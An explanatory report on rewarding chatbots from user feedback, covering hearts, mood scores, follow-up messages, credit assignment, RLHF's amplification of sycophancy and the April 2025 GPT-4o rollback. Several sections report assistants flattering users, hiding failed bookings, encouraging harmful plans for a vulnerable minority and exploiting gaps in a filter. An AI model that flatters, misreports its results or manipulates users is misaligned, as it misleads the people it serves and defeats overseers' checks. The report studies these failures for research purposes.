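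Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 enthusiasts and 1,000 casual users. Of the enthusiasts, 80% return in the second week and 20% give a heart. Of the casual users, 30% return and 2% give a heart. Suppose also that within each group, people who give hearts are no more likely to return than the others. Overall, 75% of the people who gave a heart return, compared with 52% of those who didn't. Yet if training doubled the number of hearts in both groups, the same number of people would return as before. Adjusting for how many prompts people send on the first day removes some of this difference between kinds of user, but two people who send the same number can still differ in how much they like chatbots. Meta's live test could have shown whether training for hearts makes more people return by comparing how many users each version kept, but it was designed to measure how often users gave hearts.

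Even if more hearts did cause more people to return, those people would not necessarily be better off. Nadia, who handed over her invoices, and Ruth, who no longer trusts herself to write to her sister, would both be active in every second week. The caterer might get a frank answer, make up her mind and have no reason to open the app again until spring. The company would then count her as a lost user, even though hers was its most useful conversation. Checking a signal against retention can show that it matters to the company's business, but finding out whether it matters to wellbeing would require measuring how users' lives were going.

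### Rewards built from affect

A heart is a rating that people choose to give. An assistant can instead be rewarded for how the user seems to feel. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) tried this using facial expressions and a program that draws simple sketches of cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. They showed 334 of the sketches to 28 people while software read the viewers' expressions through their webcams. In a small pilot, smiling had been associated with higher ratings and frowning with lower ones. They adjusted the readings for each person's usual expression, trained a model to predict the reaction to a sketch, and used it to steer the program towards sketches that should produce more smiles and fewer frowns.

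In a blind comparison, people preferred the new sketches 2,843 times and the old ones 1,770 times. The new cats had larger, smiling faces with whiskers. But viewers also smiled at the idea of a computer drawing, at themselves on the webcam and, in one case, at a scribble. Their expressions grew sadder as they saw more sketches, so the same drawing could get a different reward depending on when it appeared.

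A year later, a related team turned to conversation. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) computed rewards from 14,232 earlier exchanges between people and over 40 early chatbots. The rewards included how positive the user's reply sounded, how many words the user typed, how long the conversation lasted and how many times the user wrote "ha". They trained a separate bot on each reward, and 90 paid workers chatted with the bots and rated them. The bot trained on sentiment had the highest total rating, 15.4. A bot trained on users' votes, which were too rare to be very useful for training, scored 13.0, though the margins of error overlapped.

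In the same study, bots trained without a penalty for departing from the starting model's language asked a question at every turn and filled each reply to its maximum length with near-nonsense. With the penalty, the bots stayed intelligible and became polite and cheerful. They drew more positive reactions than the starting model, but people did not rate them as better to talk to.

More recent work often trains models without human feedback. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on conversations with a simulated user, a character played by a second language model, DeepSeek-V3. Each character has a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator writes out the character's thoughts and updates a mood score from 0 to 100. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the whole conversation. Wang and colleagues call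 these rewards "verifiable" because each change in the score follows from written reasoning about the character, which a researcher can inspect. However, researchers can't check the score against a person's feelings, because the user is simulated.

After training, the model's average on a benchmark of such conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the best commercial models of the time. The same simulator supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the gain may come from learning what DeepSeek-V3 scores highly. Praise and expressions of empathy became much more common over training, while advice stayed rare. This roughly matches Wang and colleagues' instructions to the model, which were to improve a friend's mood or become closer to them, but it gives little help to somebody with a practical problem such as cash flow.

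Whoever designs the characters also decides what pleases them. A simulated caterer will lower her rating after a warning about late payments if she secretly wants to hear that she is brave, but raise it if she wants her figures checked. Wang and colleagues tried a more reserved and demanding set of characters, expecting models to learn more from them, but the best model trained on these characters scored only 66.4 on the original benchmark.

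Successors from 2026 simulate feelings in more detail. *EmoLLM* (2026) rewards the predicted improvement in a user's emotional state over a conversation, and separately rewards factual and logical consistency. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks one number for each simulated user's negative emotion and another for their willingness to engage with and trust the assistant. Besides users who need comfort, its scenarios include users who press the assistant to drop a boundary it should keep. All 15 models tested left these users in a worse state than they started in.

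Zhu and colleagues also checked their two simulators, each of which favoured its own model. The simulator built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked that model second, for example, while the one built on Qwen3-Max ranked it tenth. With those cases removed, the two rankings agreed closely (0.93). People also tried pairs of models in the same scenarios and picked the better one, and the resulting ranking correlated with the simulators' at 0.82 and 0.70. The simulators therefore capture much of what people notice. But the people were judging which model handled a scenario better, not reporting how they felt, and the comparison covered the 15 existing models, not the ones Zhu and colleagues trained on simulated feelings.

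*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses separate rewards for emotional relief and "cognitive growth", such as seeing a problem differently or planning what to do. The simulator gives more weight to guidance when the user is moderately aroused, and to comfort when the user is very agitated or very flat. Four annotators who read complete conversations preferred this system to RLVER on most measures.

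| Work | What it treats as the feeling | Did a human feel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues, 2018 | Expressions that software finds on a viewer's face | Yes, though sometimes about something other than the sketch |
| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | Positive or negative wording in the user's reply | Probably, but nobody asked |
| Wang and colleagues | A simulated user's final mood score | No |
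| *EmoLLM* | A predicted change in emotional state | No human reports it |
| Zhu and colleagues | A simulated user's negative emotion and trust | No |
| Bo and colleagues | A simulated user's relief and understanding | No |

Simulation lets a developer try a harsh reply on a simulated widower without hurting anyone, then return to the same moment and try a gentler one. But inferring a real person's feelings from text is already unreliable, and with a simulated user, the score must also match what some real person would have felt. None of these simulated-user studies measured people's momentary feelings as they talked to the trained models.

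### Learning from what users say next

Users also give feedback without pressing a button, by writing "that's wrong", rephrasing a question, or saying thanks. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every message after the first in 109 real conversations. They sorted feedback into praise and four negative types: rephrasing a request, pointing out a mistake, pointing out a mistake and correcting it, and asking for something missing. Later in conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise.

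This feedback is far more plentiful than hearts, but it is hard to detect automatically. When Liu and colleagues asked a language model to find feedback in whole conversations, it caught only 36% of the messages that contained any. Praise can also be a bad sign. In one of their two collections, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model to break its rules, and users praised it for complying. Rewarding every reply that users praised would therefore reward some rule-breaking.

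Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints was useful for training. They had a stronger model rewrite replies that users had complained about, using either the complaint or the original question alone, and trained smaller models on the results. Using the complaints raised scores in three of four comparisons on a set of short questions. On longer and more complex questions it lowered scores in all four, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation they offer is that the harder questions were already precise, and a model that has learned to guess what users want but haven't said may follow precise instructions less closely.

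In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) disagree that the feedback is at fault. They inserted errors into good replies, such as deleting a condition from a database command so that it would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked models to improve the replies with and without feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. On real user complaints, the large model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%.

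They then took the real cases in which only the version with feedback had fixed the problem and asked a strong language model which reply was better. It picked the corrected reply 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one, so earlier studies that relied on such judges may have underestimated what feedback can do. The evidence is convincing for the inserted errors, where the right answer was known. It is weaker for real complaints, because another model judged whether each complaint had been dealt with, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

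Fixing a reply after seeing the complaint is also easier than learning to write a better first reply for someone else. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge which complaints should apply to everyone asking the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% should. For example, one person may ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan, but the next person who asks may well want cheese.

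*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to learn from the user's next message without sorting it into types. The model computes word probabilities for its earlier reply twice, first in the original context and then with the user's follow-up added, and training moves the first set towards the second. Suppose the assistant told the caterer that her clients would pay on the day, and she answered that the contract says sixty days. With her message in view, "on the day" becomes unlikely and "after sixty days" likely, so training corrects the words that were wrong. Training on real conversations this way improved models on standard tests. But if she had answered, "Please be more positive about this," the same method would teach the assistant to be more positive from the start, whether or not she would endorse that on reflection.

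### Sharing one rating among twenty replies

If the caterer has a twenty-turn conversation and gives it four stars, the developer has only one rating to use in adjusting twenty replies. Ideally, each reply would get credit for the difference it made, which is the average rating after that reply minus the average rating if the assistant had said what it usually says at that point. Developers have to approximate this difference because a single conversation shows only one of the paths it could have taken.

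The simplest approximation gives every reply in a conversation the same credit. RLVER does this, and so does the usual form of group relative policy optimisation, which generates several conversations from the same starting point and rewards each according to how far it beats the group's average. If the caterer's rating is one point above average, all twenty replies become more likely, including any bad ones. Over many conversations these errors tend to cancel, because bad replies appear more often in badly rated conversations. But this takes a lot of data. If each reply independently raises or lowers the rating by one point, a good and a bad version of one reply differ by two points, while the other nineteen replies typically shift the rating by about 4.4 points. The difference would reach twice its standard error after about 38 conversations with each version.

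Another approach gives all the credit to the last reply. This is natural when the user reacts to a particular message, and Meta's reward model predicts the heart from that message and the conversation before it. Han and colleagues recognise that a heart may be a response to something earlier. They tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from separately labelled replies instead of direct comparisons, and found a loss of only about 3%. But every label in that experiment was about the final reply, so the result doesn't show how to handle a heart given for the previous answer. Liu and colleagues also assume that a follow-up message is about the last reply, and list this as a limitation.

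A compromise is to pass credit for good reactions back to earlier replies, shrinking it at each step, as the 2019 study of sentiment did. If the credit shrinks by a tenth per reply, the first of twenty replies gets about 14% of what the last one gets. This is sensible if most replies have short-lived effects, but it undervalues an early question that made the whole conversation useful.

With a score after every reply, a developer can do better, at least in principle. Zhu and colleagues start with the credit for the whole conversation and adjust it for each turn:

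credit for a reply = conversation's credit + α × (change after this reply − average change per reply)

where α sets how much the turn-by-turn changes matter. Subtracting the average makes the adjustments add up to zero, so they move credit between replies without making the conversation as a whole look better or worse. Their small model went from −22.4 to +22.4 on their benchmark with this formula. Without subtracting the average it reached +10.0, and with one shared credit for all turns it reached only −4.9.

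These gains are large, but they are in simulated feeling, and feelings can be a poor guide to which replies deserve credit. The caterer's frank conversation is an example, assuming each of her six reports follows one reply. She starts at 0 and reports 1, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 4, so the changes are +1, −4, +2, +2, +2 and +1, with an average of 0.67. If she rates the conversation one point above average and α is 0.5, the warning about late payments gets 1 + 0.5 × (−4 − 0.67), or −1.33. Every other reply gets more than +1. Training would make the warning less likely and the encouraging help with her figures more likely, although she needed the help only because of the warning.

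Bo and colleagues try to capture such delayed effects by returning the simulated user to the state before a reply, letting the conversation continue for a few turns, and crediting the reply with the total change. Looking two turns ahead worked best, because over three turns the later replies added too much noise. Two turns is too short for the caterer. In her second report after the warning she reports −1, two points lower than before it, and she doesn't exceed her earlier level until the fourth.

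| Method | Credit for the warning | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Same credit for every reply | +1 | One rating |
| All credit to the last reply | 0 | One rating |
| Credit shrinking by a tenth per reply | +0.66 | One rating |
| Rating adjusted for each change in feeling | −1.33 | A rating and a feeling score after every reply |
| Change in feeling over two turns | −2 | A simulated user who can repeat the same moment |

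The last figure is in points of feeling, so only its sign is comparable with the others. The crude methods credit the warning more favorably here than the precise ones do. Dividing credit more finely helps an assistant learn whatever the score measures, and if the score measures momentary feelings, the assistant will also learn more quickly which replies upset people.

A second score can correct for this. Suppose the warning lowers the caterer's mood by 2 but raises her understanding by 4. Bo and colleagues average the two scores when one rises and the other falls, so the warning gets +1. They chose equal weights in such cases so that a gain on one score could not make up for harm on the other. Averaging still allows that, although here it produces a better result. But the understanding score is simulated too, and a false but persuasive warning might raise it just as much.

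Developers can't return real users to an earlier moment, but they can get closer to the ideal by varying one reply at random across many similar conversations and comparing the ratings at the end. This is slow because each reply they want to learn about needs its own comparison. Asking the user which reply mattered most is quicker. The caterer could point to the warning, and her answer would assign credit better than any of the formulas, provided she already knew the warning was true.

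## Why the signal misleads once a model is trained on it

Training can turn users' mild preference for flattery into an assistant that flatters most of the time, even if the developer has solved the problem of dividing credit and knows exactly how often users approve of each reply.

### How a ten-point gap becomes 88%

Suppose the starting model gives each of the caterer's two replies half the time. This time the reward is the share of users who tap thumbs-up, which is 60% for the encouraging reply, a flattering one, and 50% for the frank one. A model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it gives its possible replies. The RLHF formula finds the best policy by weighting each reply by exp(reward/τ). With the penalty strength τ at 0.05, the weights are

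flattering reply: 0.5 × exp(0.60/0.05) = 0.5 × exp(12)

frank reply: 0.5 × exp(0.50/0.05) = 0.5 × exp(10)

The flattering reply's weight is exp(2), or about 7.4, times the frank reply's. After rescaling, the assistant flatters 7.4/8.4 of the time, or 88%.

Average approval rises only from 55% to 59%, so a developer watching that figure would see a modest improvement, even though frank replies fell from one in two to about one in eight. The formula favors whichever reply users approve of more often, so if the frank reply had led by ten points, its share would have risen to 88% instead. The harm comes from users slightly preferring the reply that serves them worse.

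The result also depends on the starting model. The same gap multiplies the odds of flattery by 7.4 whatever they were before, so if the model gave a flattering reply 5% of the time before training, it would give it 28% of the time afterward.

### When training makes an assistant more sycophantic

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) extend this calculation to models with many possible replies. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, such as the caterer's belief that clients pay on the day, and sort the replies into those that agree with it and those that correct it. They prove that training increases agreement exactly when the weight exp(reward/τ) is higher, on average, among the agreeing replies. If the penalty is strong enough, comparing the two groups' average rewards suffices.

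These two tests can give different results. Suppose every correcting reply has a reward of 0.50, while nine in ten agreeing replies get 0.45 and the tenth, which is brilliantly worded, gets 0.80. The agreeing replies average 0.485, so light training (τ = 1) slightly favours correction, and agreement falls from 50% to 49.8%. Heavier training (τ = 0.05) strongly favours the brilliantly worded replies, and agreement rises to about 98%. A developer who tested the assistant only after light training could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about heavier training.

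Shapira and colleagues trace the bias in the reward to annotators' choices between a reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits those choices, the average reward is higher for agreement exactly when the annotators' average log-odds of choosing agreement are above zero. Strong preferences count more than mild ones in this average, so if annotators choose agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the correction gets the higher average reward.

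They conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because she is likely to share the mistake. If so, a user's thumbs-up would be riskier to train on than an independent annotator's comparison.

To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had another model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher on average and decreased on the others, so optimisation made answers more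 truthful on most of these prompts. However, these questions had known answers, and reward models may do worse on questions that don't, such as whether to leave a job.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy that subtracts just enough from the reward of replies that agree with a false belief to hold agreement at its starting rate. In the caterer's case, this means subtracting 0.10, the flattering reply's entire lead. Of all the policies that don't increase agreement, the resulting one is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. But the developer needs software that can recognise agreement with a false belief, including agreement by selective emphasis, and the model may learn to exploit that software's mistakes. If the model was too agreeable to begin with, the remedy leaves it as agreeable as before. The proofs assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, so they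 describe a tendency in real training but can't predict its exact size.

### Raters who are not typical users

The approval rates so far cover all users, but a developer sees only the ratings that some users choose to give. Suppose 90% of users approve of the frank reply 60% of the time and the flattering one 50% of the time. The other 10%, who talk to the assistant every evening, approve of the frank reply 30% of the time and the flattering one 90% of the time. Across all users, the frank reply leads by 57% to 54%. If the evening users supply half the ratings, the flattering reply leads by 70% to 45%. With τ at 0.05, training on all users' opinions would reduce flattery from 50% to 35%, while training on the ratings received would raise it to over 99%.

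Sharma and colleagues warn that their own data, over 500,000 conversations that Claude users had chosen to rate, differ from ordinary traffic and may over-represent problematic conversations. The mix can also change over time. As models make fewer basic errors, fewer people have reason to complain about code that doesn't run, so conversations about personal troubles may become a larger share of the ratings.

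*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes related difficulties in training Meta's chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the useful clarifying question before it, so models that predicted thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. The balance of positive and negative ratings also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore score well by detecting the kind of conversation without assessing the reply.

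A developer can reduce this problem by asking a random sample of users for ratings, or by giving more weight to groups that rarely rate. Neither would help if the people who answer still differ from those who don't in ways the developer can't see.

### A correlation that breaks under training

Even a perfect sample of users can rate only the replies they saw. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this fact. It calls a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that a starting policy produces. For example, average vehicle speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two correlate with ordinary human drivers. Reward hacking occurs when a system trained on the proxy ends up with less true reward than the starting policy had.

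Laidlaw and colleagues trained systems on such proxies in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose control, and in RLHF. In all four settings, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below its starting level. They prove that a penalty for moving away from the starting policy can guarantee a minimum improvement, and that weaker correlations need heavier penalties. They recommend measuring this distance with the χ² divergence instead of the usual Kullback-Leibler divergence, because χ² more strongly discourages making rare behaviour common. For example, raising a reply's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 contributes about 0.46 to the Kullback-Leibler divergence and 9.8 to χ². *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

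The correlation in this definition is an average over everything the starting policy does. It can be strongly positive overall but negative for a small group of conversations, such as those about leaving a job. A penalty based on the overall correlation would then be too weak for that group.

Nie and colleagues trained a chatbot to increase engagement, using a reward that came mainly from a model of annotators' preferences, but with real users the correlation between reward and engagement failed to hold. On real users' conversations, the reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually strong result. On internal testers' conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In a week-long test, people who used the twelfth version engaged 2.9% less than people who used the previous one, which had brought an 18.2% gain. Emoji use had also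 jumped.

Nie and colleagues now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning sign, though they base the threshold on only a handful of releases. They also chose not to train directly on predicted thumbs-up, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. The chatbot that Han and colleagues trained learned to say goodbye too often for this reason. Nie and colleagues were aiming for engagement, so the failure of their twelfth version is evidence that a score can stop predicting even what a company wants. It doesn't show whether more engagement would have been good for anyone.

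Some changes during training don't come from the reward. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues scored replies with all emojis removed, so emojis couldn't affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the assistant was imitating earlier messages in the conversations.

Optimising for a preference signal doesn't always make it misleading. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, such as a ready-made moral verdict on someone's partner. Picking the reply that a standard preference model scored highest changed the rate of disempowering answers little. Choosing among 32 replies is fairly mild optimisation, but the result suggests that a preference model trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness can avoid a bias found in raw thumbs-up data.

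### A model that changes the rater

A developer can fix a broken correlation, at least for a while, by collecting ratings of the new replies. This doesn't work if the assistant has changed the raters' tastes. Suppose that after a month of flattery, users find frankness rude, and their approval of the frank reply falls from 50% to 35%. The flattering reply now leads by 25 points instead of 10. If the developer retrains on the new ratings with τ at 0.05, the odds of flattery go up by a factor of 148 instead of 7.4. This happens even though the ratings are sincere, come from the right people, and concern the assistant's current replies.

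Here the assistant has changed users' standards. It can also change their mood, as when a warm opening makes someone rate a weak answer more generously. It can change their beliefs too, and Sharma and colleagues found signs of this in ratings of Claude. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was much lower when users appeared to have acted against their own values, often because they had sent a message the assistant wrote and regretted it. People who notice a mistake can complain about it, but those who still believe something false have no reason to. These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

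Careful reasoning may not be enough to protect users from a sycophantic chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires but doesn't realise that the chatbot is sycophantic. The simulation ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy. More sycophancy led to more conversations in which the user became convinced of something false, and it did more damage than a chatbot's ordinary factual errors. Real people reason less well than this user, but they may suspect flattery.

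### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI said the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

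In its first statement that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A fuller account on 2 May described several changes in the update, including better use of feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

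A developer can weaken a signal in this way without changing the signal itself. Suppose the primary reward favours the frank reply by 0.05 and the thumbs reward favours the flattering one by 0.10. If the thumbs reward gets a fifth of the total weight, the frank reply leads by 0.02, and with τ at 0.05 the assistant flatters 40% of the time. If it gets half, the flattering reply leads by 0.025, and the assistant flatters 62% of the time. These weights are invented because OpenAI's account gives none.

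OpenAI did not establish that the thumbs reward alone caused the problem. In what it called an early assessment, it said only that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The natural test would be to repeat the update without the thumbs reward, but OpenAI's account doesn't include this.

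OpenAI is more definite about why it released the update. The model did well on its standard tests, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares a small group of users given the new version with everyone else, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

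The A/B test could not have been much of a check on the thumbs reward, because it also relied on thumbs data, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If users tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will also do well when tested on approval. The testers were the only people in the process judging something other than user approval.

OpenAI said it would let behavioural problems, including deception and personality issues, block a release even when A/B tests are favourable. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, invite some users to try new versions early, and announce even subtle changes. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be small.

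### Training on simulated users

Six months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the effects of training directly on users' approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained small models on feedback from simulated users in conversations about personal problems, travel bookings, risky choices and politics. Within a few rounds of training, the models learned to encourage harmful plans, hide failed bookings and agree with extreme opinions whenever this earned approval.

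In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves and treated everyone else well.

The weighting formula explains why a small minority's preferences can still shape how the assistant treats them. Suppose 2% of users approve of flattery 90% of the time and frankness 50%, while the rest approve of flattery 50% of the time and frankness 60%. An assistant trained with τ at 0.05 that can't tell the two groups apart flatters everyone 14.2% of the time. If users' messages reveal which group they belong to, the formula applies to each group separately, and the assistant flatters the 2% almost always and the others 11.9% of the time. The overall rate falls to 13.7%, so a test that measured only the average would show a slight improvement.

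Williams and colleagues similarly found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely detected the change. The remedies they tried were only partly effective. Adding conventional safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

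Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to approve of harmful replies, and they concede that one of their settings was unrealistic. The study is therefore good evidence that an assistant can learn to exploit such users if they exist, but it doesn't show how many real users are like this.

Later studies suggest more caution about simulations. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared models' conversations with real people and with simulated users. Simulated users were more sycophantic than the models, while real people were less so. In conversations with real people, sycophancy on either side tended to increase it on the other, but models became less sycophantic after a simulated user became more so. A simulation could therefore miss the gradual escalation that matters most here. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, the choice of model to play the user hardly affected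 sycophancy rates but heavily affected another measure. The sycophancy rates for three recent models ranged from about 40% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to about 70% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sycophancy has clearly outlasted the models of 2024, but these figures don't show how much of it comes from training on users' feedback.

Other researchers have tried changing the reward. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) combines a reward for succeeding at a task, such as a negotiation, with a penalty for deceiving the other party over the whole conversation. The method tracks what the listener believes, which a thumbs-up doesn't record. But a model judges the deception, so an assistant trained this way could still learn to mislead in ways the judge overlooks.

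### Which version of the user should score the result?

If an assistant changes what someone wants, whether it served her may depend on whether she judges by her old preferences or her new ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving a person a different reward function for each state of mind, including her beliefs, emotions and preferences. The assistant's actions can change her state of mind.

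Their simplest example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them once exposed. He scores the first exposure −100, and after it converts him, he scores each later one +100. Over three exposures, the scores he gives at the time total +100. By his original preferences, he would score all three −100, for a total of −300. By his final preferences, he would score all three +100, for a total of +300. Each total correctly records what some version of Bob wants.

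Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose scores count.

| Who scores the result | Why one might choose this | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The user at each moment | She is the one living through it | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| The user at the end | People's judgement often improves with time | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user at the start | Winning over her later self earns nothing | It can hold her to values she has outgrown |
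| The user as she would have become without the assistant | It allows for ordinary growth | The assistant earns nothing for helping her grow further, and some unwanted influence still pays |
| The user at each moment, with no influence on her wants allowed | It rules out manipulation | There may be almost nothing the assistant can do |
| The user now, looking one step ahead | Long schemes earn nothing | Quick tricks still pay, and the assistant can't plan |
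| One chosen version of her | It works if the choice is right | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version she could become, each with a veto | No version of her is worse off than without the assistant | Often only doing nothing passes |

Carroll and colleagues think recommendation systems trained on clicks come closest to using the user's judgment at each moment. Ordinary RLHF is more like using the user's judgment at the end, because annotators rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. These comparisons are rough, but they help explain why training can reward flattery.

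Judging an assistant by the user's original preferences can fail badly, even though it seems the safest correction. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. It would also have changed him, even though it got no reward for the change itself.

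How far ahead the assistant looks also matters. Converting Bob increases the reward only from the third exposure, so an assistant that looked one step ahead would leave him alone. But the same assistant would choose clickbait, which gets a click today and reduces trust tomorrow. Looking further ahead would lead it to avoid some delayed harms like this one, but would also make other kinds of influence worthwhile, so no single setting removes the problem.

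Reflective endorsement is one of the options that choose a single version of the user, in this case one who is informed, calm and unmanipulated. A developer who chooses this version has a reason to ignore Bob's conversion, but still has to work out what that user would want. The framework gives little help with this because it assumes that everyone's preferences are already known. It also can't directly express a wish about one's own wishes, such as the caterer's wish not to keep returning to the comforting assistant.

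Giving every version of the user a veto avoids choosing between them, and would still allow many everyday tasks. Nadia could still hand over her invoices, while Ruth's earlier self would veto handing over her messages to her sister. But this framework counts passing emotions as states of mind, so the caterer also has a veto in the minutes after she learns about the late payments. If she would rather not have been told at that moment, the assistant is not allowed to warn her.

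## Whether pleasant and highly rated conversations serve users

The incentives that training creates would matter less if the conversations people enjoy usually did them good. Testing this requires measuring, in the same people, both a signal that a developer might train on and something closer to their interests. Several teams have done this. None could observe reflective endorsement directly, so they relied on mental-health questionnaires, people's willingness to repair a quarrel, and signs that users regretted what they had done.

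### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone used the same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, but the researchers varied how "relationship-seeking" it was. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had its own experiences and seems invested in the user, while a relationship-avoiding one is cold and formal.

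Kirk and colleagues controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. The trial used five settings, from very cold (the whole vector subtracted) to very warm (the whole vector added). They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations.

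After each conversation, people rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was from 0 to 100. In the first conversation, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher for engagingness than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the lead was only 4 points, because scores for the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while scores for the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. The relationship-seeking versions had no lead in helpfulness (0.2 points, well within the margin of error), and this didn't change over the month.

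So the answer a developer gets depends a lot on when they ask and what they ask about. Suppose a developer divides these scores by 100, uses them as the reward, and trains a model that starts out warm half the time, with τ set to 0.05. Training on the engagingness scores from the first conversation would make the model warm 90% of the time, compared with 69% for the engagingness scores from the twentieth conversation and 51% for the helpfulness scores.

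Ratings can change with familiarity even if the chatbot stays the same. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some used a chatbot that had information about them from a survey or earlier sessions, and others used one that had none. Repeated use changed how competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. A developer who compares ratings from an old model's regular users with ratings from a new model's first-time users may therefore be measuring familiarity as much as quality.

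### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience, which means taking pleasure in it, and wanting it, which means being driven to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but one can be strong while the other is weak. Someone may open a phone app thirty times a day although she enjoys it much less than she did in the first week. In severe cases, such as drug addiction or compulsive gambling, people keep pursuing something that gives them little pleasure and harms them.

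Among the signals developers use, a heart or a high score for engagingness is mostly evidence of liking, while return visits are evidence of wanting. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish, reports that participants used the app 3.49 days a week when the study required only two, and treats this as a sign of the app's intrinsic appeal. It may well be, but the number of days doesn't show whether participants enjoyed the app or had merely got into the habit of opening it.

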